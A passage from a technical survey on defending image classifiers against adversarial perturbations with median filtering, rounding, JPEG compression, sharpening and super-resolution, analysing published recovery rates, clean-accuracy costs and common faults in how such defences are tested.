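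A smaller drop also matters. If an adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy in the invented case from 64.5% to 15%, g would fall to 10 points and the break-even share would rise to 37.5%.

### Common faults in tests

Many researchers test only images that the classifier labels correctly before any perturbation. This is right for measuring the recovery rate, but it distorts clean and robust accuracy. In the invented case, 950 images meet this condition, and robust accuracy over them would be 67.9% instead of 64.5%. Clean accuracy would start at 100%, so the filter could not raise it, and images that the classifier originally got wrong but the filter fixed would not be counted.

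Stricter selection of the test images can raise or lower the recovery rate. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images, photographed them and checked whether the right label came back. In a random sample, it came back for 72.2% of the images flipped by a targeted attack with many small steps at ε = 16 grey levels. When they kept only images that the attack had flipped with high confidence, the rate was 87.5%. For FGSM at the same ε, the stricter selection lowered the rate from 12.5% to 5.1%. Each experiment used only 102 images, so this second difference could be chance.

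Sometimes it's unclear which images a published percentage covers. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested six kinds of filter on 500 images that three networks all labelled correctly. Their formula for "defense success rate" divides by all the images, so it describes robust accuracy on preselected images. But their best result, 52.23%, is not a whole number of images out of 500. It equals 246 out of 471, and 471 is the number of images the attack had made that network mislabel, so the figure appears to be a recovery rate.

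Tuning the filter on the test images is another mistake. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists "data snooping" and "biased parameter selection" among ten recurring pitfalls. Suppose ten filter settings all have a true recovery rate of 50%, and a researcher tries each on 100 flipped images. If the results are independent, the best setting will score about 58% on average, by luck. Mukta and colleagues report each filter's best setting on the same images they used to find it. The remedy is to choose the setting on separate images and run the test set once. Xu and colleagues call a related shortcut, picking the best filter for each attack, "unrealistically optimistic", because the operator would have to know the attack in advance.

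A before-and-after picture shows only that the filter can restore a label. If the filter restores 10% of images whose labels were changed by an attack, a researcher who tries 50 will find about five good illustrations. Trying many filters on one picture is even less informative. If each of ten filters has an independent 20% chance of restoring the label, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. The researcher can pick out the successful filter only by knowing the right label, which isn't available to a classifier running in a car.

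Small samples leave a wide margin of error. For a share r measured on n images, the usual 95% confidence interval is

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

The 95% confidence interval for the share of images a filter restores widens as the number of test images falls. It runs from 64% to 70% when the filter restores 600 of 900 images, and from 57% to 76% when it restores 60 of 90. For 6 of 9, the usual formula is too crude, and a better method gives roughly 35% to 88%. Xu and colleagues used 100 images per collection for each attack, so a difference of four or five images between two of their filters could easily be chance. Mukta and colleagues do report intervals, and even where a filter restored none of 500 labels, the interval extends to 0.7%.

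Testing with only one weak attack is also a fault, though it isn't obvious which attacks are weak against filters. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test and many defences withstand it almost perfectly. But a filter that fails against FGSM won't necessarily do worse against a stronger static attack, although Mukta and colleagues, who used only FGSM, argue that it must do worse against any stronger attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' random samples, photographing the image restored 12.5% of labels after FGSM and 72.2% after the many-step attack. They suggest that the subtler perturbations of many-step attacks are easier to destroy. A static test that left out FGSM could therefore make a filter look better than it is.

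### Image quality is a different question

Papers on image restoration usually report how closely the processed image matches the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values, and converts it to decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a closer match between two images. If every pixel value is off by 8 grey levels, the mean squared error (MSE) is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 dB.

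The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C)(2σ₁₂ + D) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C)(σ₁² + σ₂² + D))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which measures how much the two patterns rise and fall together. C and D are small constants that keep the division stable. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1.

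Neither formula involves the classifier. An FGSM perturbation of 8 grey levels and random noise of ±8 grey levels both give a PSNR of about 30 dB, although FGSM flips far more labels. At the smallest ε that Mukta and colleagues tested, the attacked images had a PSNR of 51 dB, well above the 40 dB they treat as visually lossless, but one of their networks, ResNet50, still mislabelled 94% of them.

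Mukta and colleagues also checked whether filters with a higher PSNR restored more labels on ResNet50. The rank correlation was −0.31 (p = 0.28), so they found no reliable relationship, though with so few filter settings they could have missed a real one. The mislabelled 51 dB images are stronger evidence that PSNR cannot replace label accuracy as a measure of correction.

Combining the measures does not solve the problem. Mukta and colleagues use an overall score that weights restored labels at 0.5, PSNR (capped at 40 dB) at 0.3 and SSIM at 0.2. At the smallest ε, leaving the image unfiltered would restore no labels but still score about 0.50. The 5 × 5 median filter, which restored 22% of the labels on ResNet50, scored 0.55.

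### Controls for a sound test

Most of these faults are easy to avoid, and a few extra measurements help to explain the result:

- Run the unattacked images through the same filter with the same settings. Without this figure nobody can calculate c. Xu and colleagues point out that Kurakin and colleagues left it out when they tested JPEG compression.

- Add random noise of the same size as the perturbation, and filter those images too. If the classifier in the invented case labelled 88% of them correctly, close to the 89% for clean images, most of the further drop to 64.5% would come from the perturbation's direction, not its size. Noise also checks the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If one of them flips a label that the attack could not, the attack needs improving.

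- Test several values of ε, and plot accuracy against ε. Accuracy should fall as ε grows, and a rise suggests that the attack is faulty. At an L∞ limit of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image into plain grey, so no classifier can truly do better than guessing there.

- Retrain the classifier on filtered images. This helps to separate the information that the filter destroys from the errors that occur because the classifier has never seen filtered images. If retraining raised clean accuracy with the filter from 89% to 93% and left the gain under attack unchanged, the break-even share would drop from 9.2% to 3.3%. The researcher has to recompute the attack on the retrained classifier, since perturbations made for the old one would test only how well they transfer.

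- Attack the filter and classifier together. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen defences and argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test. Standard attack programs may not be enough. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence from their public ranking because no standard attack measures them reliably: those with zero gradients (for example from rounding pixel values), those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation for every image. Developers of such corrections have to design an attack for their own system.

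## Median filtering and other smoothing

Smoothing filters require less computation than other forms of correction. They compute each new pixel value from the values around it, need no training, and work in front of any classifier. In tests by Mukta and colleagues, blurring an image took 0.15 milliseconds, while classifying it on the same hardware took 390 to 844 milliseconds. The median filter has the longest record of tests against attacks, and its reported recovery rates range from 0% to 98%.

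### How a median filter works

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces the pixel at its centre with the middle value in the window. Suppose a 3 × 3 window in a grey image holds the values 50, 52, 51, 49, 255, 50, 53, 51 and 52, where the 255 at the centre is a white dot. Sorted, they are 49, 50, 50, 51, 51, 52, 52, 53 and 255. The middle value is 51, so the dot vanishes. An averaging filter would give 74 and leave a pale smudge.

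If the centre is set back to 50 and an L∞ attack shifts the nine values by +8, −8, +8, +8, −8, +8, −8, +8 and +8, the window holds 58, 44, 59, 57, 42, 58, 45, 59 and 60. Its median is 58, but would be 51 without the attack, so the attack still changes the filter's output by 7 grey levels, compared with 8 for each input pixel.

| 3 × 3 patch | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51 | 50.9 |
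| One white dot | 51 | 73.7 |
| Every value shifted by 8 | 58 | 53.6 |

A 3 × 3 median filter removes up to four extreme values out of nine, however extreme they are, but when six of the nine values shift upward, the median shifts upward too. Averaging lets upward and downward shifts partly cancel. On a perfectly flat area, the median filter leaves a chessboard pattern of +8 and −8 unchanged, because the centre and four corners of every window have the same sign and only the other four pixels have the opposite sign. Averaging over the same window reduces the pattern to less than one grey level.

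Isolated random dots are easy to filter out. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran turned random pixel values black or white until Google's image-labelling service returned only unrelated labels. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, they had to change 14.25% of the values on average. After they smoothed the noisy pictures, the service returned mostly the original labels. They used a weighted average designed for such noise, but a median should also do well, since at that density fewer than one 3 × 3 window in 2,000 would contain five white or five black values. This is weak evidence about attacks, because attackers choose their changes rather than making them at random.

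Median filters became popular in photography because they keep edges sharp. Where a dark area meets a light one along a straight line, most of the pixels in each window lie on one side, and the filter picks a value from that side. But the filter erases thin lines, because most of the pixels in the window belong to the background. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 window, and a line two pixels wide fills 10 of the 25 in a 5 × 5 window. The filter therefore removes thin strokes in a digit as well as defects of the same width.

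### Other ways to smooth an image

Several other simple filters appear in the same experiments:

- Gaussian blur is a weighted average in which nearer pixels count for more. A parameter σ (sigma) sets how far it reaches.
- Bilateral filtering also gives less weight to pixels whose brightness differs from the centre's, so it averages less across edges.
- Non-local means looks for similar small patches in a larger area around the pixel and averages those.
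- Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to a coarser scale, without looking at the neighbours.
- JPEG compression splits the image into blocks, converts each block into wave patterns and stores their strengths with limited precision, usually least for fine detail.

Rounding can enlarge a perturbation as well as remove it. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 allowed values, 17 grey levels apart. If a pixel is already at an allowed value, such as 119, rounding removes a shift of 8 in either direction. A pixel at 126 also rounds to 119, but a shift of only 2 takes it to 128, which rounds to 136, so a change of 2 grey levels becomes a change of 17.

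JPEG compression has to be severe to have much effect on a strong perturbation. Xu and colleagues cite 2016 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, in which even a quality setting of 10 out of 100 restored at most 30% of the labels that FGSM had flipped with a perturbation of 16 grey levels.

### Feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Xu and colleagues called such filters "feature squeezers" because they merge many slightly different images into one. Their 2017 experiments are still the most useful comparison of simple filters, because they tested many attacks on the same images and measured clean accuracy. The experiments used static attacks on 100 preselected images per dataset.

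The table shows the percentage of images with the right label. Ranges cover two choices of target class, and "all" is the average over every attack tested on that collection.

| Images and filter | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | All | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no filter | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 94.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit rounding | 17 | 13 | 40–47 | 0 | 20.55 | 94.55 |
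| CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding | 21 | 29 | 84 | 7–10 | 44.82 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 27 | 46 | 84–88 | 11 | 53.00 | 91.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 38 | 56 | 83–87 | 85–88 | 77.27 | 89.29 |
| ImageNet, no filter | 1 | 0 | 3–10 | 0 | 2.78 | 69.70 |
| ImageNet, 4-bit rounding | 5 | 4 | 82–84 | 38–67 | 52.11 | 68.00 |
| ImageNet, non-local means | 10 | 25 | 86–87 | 43–47 | 57.11 | 65.40 |
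| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 22 | 28 | 81–84 | 85 | 68.11 | 65.40 |
| ImageNet, 3 × 3 median | 33 | 41 | 77–79 | 79–81 | 67.22 | 62.10 |

The 2 × 2 median has the best overall average on both collections, mainly because median filters are the only ones in the table that work well against L0 attacks. This is consistent with the white dot in the patch example. With four values in the window, there is no single middle one, so the filter takes the larger of the middle two. It therefore removes one white dot per window but not two. Against the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, 4-bit rounding does about as well as the 2 × 2 median and loses less accuracy on clean images.

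The overall figure of 77.27% depends heavily on the choice of attacks. It is an unweighted average over eleven attacks, six of which are versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Against FGSM alone, the same filter reaches 38% on 100 images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 48%.

The Carlini-Wagner results hold up on a larger sample. The short note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested the 2 × 2 median filter on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a weaker network. With the filter, between 66% and 71% of the attacked images got the right label, and accuracy on clean images fell from 78.3% to 73.0%. The recovery rates are 84% to 90% of the unfiltered clean accuracy, close to the later results on 100 preselected images.

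The note also shows that filtering can defeat a targeted attack without restoring the right label. After filtering, the classifier still gave the attacker's chosen label to only about 3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, but it gave the right label to just 67% to 70%. It assigned the remaining images some other wrong label.

On CIFAR-10, the median filter costs 5.55 points of clean accuracy and gains 75 points under attack. The break-even share is therefore 5.55/(5.55 + 75) = 6.9%, and correcting for the preselected images barely changes it. The other filters give different answers:

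| CIFAR-10 filter | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy gained, all attacks | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit rounding | 0.29 | 18.28 | 1.6% |
| 4-bit rounding | 1.73 | 42.55 | 3.9% |
| Non-local means | 3.66 | 50.73 | 6.7% |
| 2 × 2 median | 5.55 | 75.00 | 6.9% |
| 2 × 2 median, FGSM only | 5.55 | 23.00 | 19.4% |

The filter that restores the most labels is thus not always the best one. By the same arithmetic, the median makes fewer errors than 4-bit rounding only if attackers perturb more than about 10.5% of the images, because rounding damages fewer clean images.

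FGSM and BIM are the two simplest attacks, yet they are the hardest to correct. Xu and colleagues suspect that their perturbations are larger than those of the newer attacks, which fits FGSM but not BIM. On ImageNet, BIM's perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack on the least likely class, whose L∞ size was also larger. Yet the 2 × 2 median filter restored only 28% of the BIM images and 81% of the Carlini-Wagner images. The attacks' goals may matter more. BIM uses all of its allowed perturbation to make the correct label less likely. A Carlini-Wagner attack only has to put the target class ahead by a chosen margin, so the correct class can remain nearly as likely as the target and become the most likely again when the filter weakens the perturbation. Nobody tested that explanation in these experiments.

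Xu and colleagues proposed using the filters to detect attacks. They did not recommend any of the filters as a defence on its own, because an attacker who knows about the filter can exploit it.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The detector classifies every image twice, once as received and once after filtering. Its score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a network gives an attacked picture of a deer a 90% probability of being a truck and 10% of being a deer, and after filtering the probabilities are 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Filtering a clean picture should change the probabilities little, so the score should be close to zero.

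When the detector uses several filters, it takes the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of clean training images exceeded it, which requires no attacked images. The best combination for CIFAR-10 used 5-bit rounding, the 2 × 2 median and non-local means, with a threshold of 1.14. It caught 84.5% of successful attacks and raised a false alarm on 4.9% of clean images. The median filter alone caught 83.6%. On ImageNet, a similar combination caught 85.9% and raised a false alarm on 8.3% of clean images.

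Like correction, detection fails when the network predicts the wrong label with the same confidence after filtering, because the detector relies on a difference between its outputs before and after filtering. The CIFAR-10 detector caught every successful Carlini-Wagner L2 attack but only 21% of successful FGSM attacks.

The CIFAR-10 detector's alarms are also unreliable when attacks are rare. If attackers perturb 1% of a million images and all the attacks succeed, the detector raises about 8,450 correct alarms and 48,800 false ones, so 85% of its alarms are false. The false-alarm rate also depends on the classifier. The detector flagged 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images when used with the weaker network in Xu and colleagues' short note, probably because that network was already unsure about many of them.

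Ordinary image compression can also look like an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a test of median filtering as a way to detect attacks on networks that recognise faked pictures, with 100 images in each category. The change in output after a 3 × 3 median filter separated attacked images from clean fakes on the network that the attack targeted, but this signal collapsed on other networks. It also failed to separate attacked images from real photographs saved as JPEGs.

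### Networks built for phones and cameras

Mukta and colleagues reported much worse results for simple filters. They used a static FGSM attack to compare ResNet50, a conventional network, with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which are designed for small devices. To save computation, the latter two use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each image channel separately and then mix the channels. The table gives recovery rates at the smallest ε and the accuracy EfficientNetB0 lost on unattacked images put through the same filter.

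| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | Clean loss, EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 median | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 44.8 points |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 36.8 points |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% | 19.6 points |
| 4-bit rounding | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% | 43.0 points |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 21.2 points |

Image quality did not predict label recovery. On ResNet50, the 5 × 5 median filter and JPEG compression restored exactly the same share of labels, although the JPEG images were 4.6 dB closer to the originals.

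The median filter's percentages, like the paper's best result, match shares of the images whose predicted label the attack changed, not of all 500 images. The 22.08% on ResNet50 is 104 out of 471, and the 13.22% on MobileNetV2 is 60 out of 454.

The size of the perturbation is unclear. The stated pixel scale runs from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.001 equals 0.001 × 255/2, or about 0.13 grey levels. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, and rounding to the nearest one would erase such a change. But the reported PSNR of 51.16 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7 grey levels. The software may have rounded every value down to a whole number after the attack, which would lower about half the values by one level and give a PSNR of 51.1 dB. The attacks may also have differed in strength between networks, since the attacked ResNet50 images had a PSNR of 26.28 dB at ε = 0.05, while the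 MobileNetV2 images reached that figure only at ε = 0.1.

The EfficientNetB0 results may reflect a scaling error. Its attacked images had a PSNR of 4.56 dB at every ε, which corresponds to a typical error of about 151 grey levels. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and leave the figure out of their comparison of image quality. But a mistake that ruined the attacked images would also explain why the attack succeeded on all 500 images at the smallest ε and why no filter at any setting restored more than 0.6% of the labels. The median filter's 0% restoration rate should carry little weight until someone repeats the experiment. The 44.8-point loss on clean images doesn't depend on the attack, so this problem need not affect it.

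Xu and colleagues had already tested such filters on a MobileNet, an earlier depthwise-separable network, although Mukta and colleagues write that nobody had tested them on networks of this kind. The MobileNet results also undercut the argument that a filter that fails against FGSM must fail against every stronger attack, since the 2 × 2 median scored 22% against FGSM and 81% to 85% against the Carlini-Wagner L2 and L0 attacks.

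Their proposal to use the filters for detection has a deeper problem. They argue that filtering changes the network's output a lot on clean images but very little on attacked ones, and they cite the gap between the clean loss and the recovery rate as evidence. But a recovery rate of zero doesn't show that the output stayed the same. If filtering changes the label of an attacked image of a dog from "cat" to "lorry", the recovery rate is still zero. The paper doesn't report how much the output changed, which is what the detector would use. Even if the argument were right, the detector would flag clean images and let attacked ones through, because it raises an alarm when the output changes a lot.

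### A competition entry

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a public contest in 2017 in which a median filter did well. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished ImageNet-style photographs, with perturbation limits between 4 and 16 grey levels. Attackers could not see or query the defences.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov placed a 2 × 2 median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks and averaged their outputs. The entry finished fourth out of 107 and labelled 91.2% of attacked images correctly. The best baseline, an adversarially trained network without a filter, scored 77.3%. Against the most damaging attack, however, Berdibekov's entry labelled only 29.2% of images correctly.

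Berdibekov's own tests, at a limit of 16 grey levels, help separate the filter's contribution from the networks'. The table shows error rates for two of the defences.

| Defence | Attack computed on | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | Other ordinary networks | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | The same four networks | 100% | 39.4% |
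| Four adversarially trained networks | Ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |

The filter helped greatly when the attacker had computed the perturbation on the same networks the filter protected. At a limit of 2 grey levels, it cut the error of the best group of adversarially trained networks from 91.9% to 10.6%. When the perturbation came from other networks, the filter barely helped the ordinary network and made the adversarially trained ones slightly worse. This fits Crawford and colleagues' distinction between network-specific perturbations, which image processing removes easily, and those that exploit patterns many networks share. But an ordinary Inception v3 network attacked directly still got every image wrong after filtering, so this isn't a general rule.

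Berdibekov speculated that median filtering was not really cleaning the images, because it helped ordinary networks so little. During the contest, other teams developed smooth perturbations that fooled smoothing defences in up to 50% to 60% of cases, an early sign that attackers who expect a filter can get past it.

### X-rays of broken bones

A frequently useful check on an average is to look at its parts. Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, report that a median filter restored 35.7% of labels for a network that sorts X-rays into ten types of fracture. The figure is an average over six attacks on 100 images, and hardly any single attack comes close to it:

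| Attack | Median | Total variation | Bilateral | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | 98% | 90% | 52% | 97% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 71% | 83% | 49% | 58% |
| SimBA | 34% | 36% | 6% | 17% |
| DeepFool | 9% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| FGSM | 1% | 22% | 34% | 2% |
| BIM | 1% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| Average | 35.7% | 42.7% | 28% | 30.3% |

Total variation denoising searches for an image that stays close to the received one but varies less overall between neighbouring pixels. It did better than the median filter on average. Both it and the bilateral filter did far better than the median filter against the two dense attacks, FGSM and BIM, but worse against the pixel attack.

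The pixel attack also shows why closeness to the original image is a poor measure of a filter's success. The attack changed the images by an average of 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Median filtering increased the average difference from the original to 0.0047, about fifteen times as large, yet it restored 98% of the labels. The filter slightly altered nearly the whole picture, but it removed the few changes that had caused the wrong labels.

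Ahmed and colleagues don't report what the filters did to unattacked X-rays, so nobody can work out a break-even share from their figures. On a second network, which locates cars and pedestrians in street scenes, all the filters restored fewer than 1% of the original predictions.

### Why the results differ

The type of attack explains more of the disagreement than anything else. On colour photographs and X-rays, median filters brought back the right label far less often after FGSM than after the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack:

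| Images | Window | Right label after FGSM | Right label after Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | 2 × 2 | 38% | 83–87% |
| ImageNet, Xu and colleagues | 2 × 2 | 22% | 81–84% |
| X-rays, Ahmed and colleagues | not stated | 1% | 71% |

Mukta and colleagues' low figures come from FGSM alone, so they should be compared with the middle column, where they are not unusual. The pattern has exceptions. On handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues' 2 × 2 median filter left 61% of images correctly labeled after FGSM and only 35% to 51% after the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, although 54% of the FGSM images were correctly labeled even without a filter. DeepFool, which makes very small changes, is another exception, since the median filter corrected 83% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 but only 9% of the X-rays. Ahmed and colleagues don't explain this gap, but some of it could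 come from the attack settings, which they adjusted by hand.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, explain geometrically why filters succeed in some cases and fail in others. They treat an ideal filter as one that leaves natural images unchanged and moves any altered image part of the way back toward the original. This moves an attacked image out of the region with the wrong label if that region begins far from the original, but can leave it inside if the region reaches close to the original. The same filter can therefore work on one network and fail on another, even when the perturbations are the same size.

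Real filters fall short of this ideal because they also change natural images. How much they change an image depends on the size of the window relative to the details in the picture, which is a particular concern for the small crops in GTSRB.

### The cost on clean images

Larger windows are expensive. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' network lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy with a 2 × 2 median and 7.6 with a 3 × 3 one. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, measured the cost of a 5 × 5 median on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which makes theirs the most precise figures available:

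| Network | No filter | 5 × 5 median | JPEG, quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.2% | 53.9% | 67.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 68.9% |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 61.3% | 70.8% |

The median filter lowered accuracy on clean images by 13 to 20 points, compared with 5 to 7 for JPEG. But it protected better than JPEG against Naseer and colleagues' strongest transferred perturbations, which could change each pixel by up to 32 grey levels.

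On ResNet50, the 5 × 5 median filter lowers clean accuracy by 14.9 points. In Mukta and colleagues' test, it restored the correct label for 104 of 500 images, a gain of at most 21 points. By a rough calculation, attackers would have to perturb more than 40% of all images before the filter reduced total errors. The two experiments used different images, so the 40% figure is imprecise, but no plausible correction would bring it near 1%.

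These networks had never seen filtered images during training, which may account for part of the loss. Stalder and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a bilateral filter in place from the start. Clean accuracy still fell, from 74.5% to 69.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose only from 3.5% to 10.0%. Adding random noise before the filter, both in training and in use, raised accuracy under FGSM to 33.9% and lowered clean accuracy by one more point. Noise alone gave 22.8% under FGSM, so the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

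## Sharpening and blending after the filter

Smoothing lowers accuracy on clean images because it weakens the edges and strokes that a classifier needs. Adding two steps after the filter can reduce this loss. Sharpening strengthens the remaining fine detail, and blending mixes the result with the received image so that clean images change less. Both steps can also bring back part of the perturbation.

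### The two formulas

Sharpening adds back a multiple of the difference between an image and its blurred copy:

sharpened = x + λ(x − blur(x))

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the sharpening. If a pixel has the value 120 and its surroundings average 100, sharpening with λ = 1 moves it to 140. A pixel of 80 in the same surroundings moves to 60, so the contrast between the two doubles.

Blending takes a weighted average of the received image and the filtered one:

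blended = αx + (1 − α)F(x)

F is the whole filter chain, here smoothing followed by sharpening, and α is the weight on the received image. The classifier gets the received image unchanged when α = 1 and only the filtered image when α = 0.

### How much of the perturbation is left

A linear filter such as Gaussian blur multiplies fine detail at each frequency by a single factor. Suppose the blur keeps 20% of the detail at one frequency. Sharpening with the same blur then multiplies what remains by 1 + λ(1 − 0.2), which is 2 when λ = 1.25, so 40% of the original detail is left. Blending this result equally with the unfiltered image brings the total to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. The table shows these steps for a perturbation of 8 grey levels and a real edge that contributes 40 grey levels at the same frequency.

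| After this step | Share left | Perturbation | Edge detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received image | 100% | 8 | 40 |
| Smoothing | 20% | 1.6 | 8 |
| Sharpening | 40% | 3.2 | 16 |
| Equal blend | 70% | 5.6 | 28 |

The perturbation is one fifth as strong as the edge in every row because a linear chain scales both by the same factor. Sharpening after a linear blur therefore has the same effect as using a weaker blur. Restoring the edge completely would take λ = 5, which would also restore the perturbation completely.

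Whether 70% is low enough depends on how far the attack pushed the scores past the decision boundary. Suppose the right label led by 1.0 before the attack, and the chain changes only the perturbation. If the attack moved the scores by 1.02, the chain leaves 0.71 of that shift, and the right label returns. If it moved them by 2.0, the chain leaves 1.4, and the wrong label stays ahead. Smoothing alone would have left 0.4 in the second case and restored the right label.

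Niu, Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy returns when only part of a perturbation is removed (*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, 2020). They knew each perturbation exactly, so they could delete a random share of it without changing the underlying image. On 10,000 ImageNet images attacked with FGSM, deleting half of the perturbation hardly helped at ε = 4 or 8 grey levels. Deleting 80% at ε = 8 raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images.

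Their other results show why. On a smaller set of images, FGSM cut the network's accuracy to 16.4% at a limit of 1 grey level, 11.0% at 2, 9.6% at 4 and 10.9% at 8. Removing 80% of an 8-level perturbation leaves 1.6 levels on average, which is still enough to fool the network on most images. By the same reasoning, a cut from 8 to 5.6 levels would barely help against this attack.

The real chain would do even less to coarse detail, because smoothing and sharpening leave it almost unchanged. Niu and colleagues split PGD perturbations into one coarse and three fine frequency bands. Deleting any one band left accuracy at 2% or less when ε was 8, but deleting the coarse band and two of the fine ones raised it to 70%.

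### Where the median differs

The 20% in the example does not apply to a median filter, because how much a median filter removes depends on the shape of the detail. If a white dot of 255 sits on a flat grey area of 51, the median filter replaces the dot with 51, and sharpening leaves the flat area unchanged. An equal blend with the received image then gives (255 + 51)/2 = 153, which restores half of the dot's contrast. Blending therefore undoes part of the correction for isolated dots, the case where median filters work best.

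Sharpening has less to repair after a median filter than after a blur. Suppose a straight edge separates pixels of value 50 from pixels of value 150. The median keeps the edge intact, and sharpening with λ = 1 and a 3 × 3 average then pushes the pixels beside it to about 17 and 183. This raises the contrast from 100 to 167 grey levels, more than the classifier saw in training. Sharpening cannot bring back a thin stroke that the median has erased, because no difference is left for λ to multiply, but blending can restore the stroke at a fraction α of its original contrast.

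### Choosing α and the order of the steps

A larger α protects clean pictures but weakens the correction. The table shows both effects, with the linear chain for the perturbation and a median filter for the stroke.

| α | Left of an 8-level perturbation, linear chain | Contrast left in a thin stroke that the median erases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.8 | 75% |
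| 1 | 8 | 100% |

Accuracy may not change linearly with these figures, because the predicted label changes only when another label's score overtakes its own. The break-even share can help decide whether to blend. It was 9.2% for the invented filter in the section on measurement, which lost 6 points and gained 59.5. If blending reduced the loss to 2 points and the gain to 30, the break-even share would fall to about 6%. If the loss were still 2 points but the gain dropped to 10, the share would rise to about 17%, and the system would do better without blending.

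The position of the blend also affects the result, even when every step is linear. Linear smoothing and sharpening can be done in either order with the same result, apart from clipping and rounding. But if the engineer blends the smoothed image with the original before sharpening, the component ends at (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) × 2 = 120%, and the perturbation grows from 8 grey levels to 9.6.

Sharpening has to come after a median filter. Sharpening the white dot first, with λ = 1 and a 3 × 3 average, darkens its eight neighbours from 51 to about 28. A 3 × 3 median then removes the dot but leaves a dark cross of five pixels, each 23 grey levels too low. Filtering first and then sharpening leaves the area flat.

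### Denoising followed by super-resolution

The closest well-tested method to the chain replaces sharpening with super-resolution, in which a neural network enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) first denoise the image with wavelets, which split it into coarse and fine components. They shrink every fine component by a threshold t and set those smaller than t to zero. With t = 10, a component of 8 becomes 0 and one of 100 becomes 90. Unlike a linear filter, this step can separate a faint perturbation from a strong edge. The super-resolution network then doubles the image's width and height.

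They tested each step alone and both together against static attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for Inception v3.

| Images | No processing | Denoising | Super-resolution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 94.0 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 31.7 | 57.3 | 92.6 | 94.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 30.5 | 32.7 | 73.3 | 79.7 |
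| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8 | 76.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| MDI²FGSM | 0.6 | 5.8 | 27.1 | 31.7 |

Super-resolution accounts for most of the improvement, but the two steps together did better than either alone on all three networks and under all nine attack settings. The combination also did the least damage to clean images. The result in the last row is weak probably because MDI²FGSM, a many-step attack, randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation already works at several scales.

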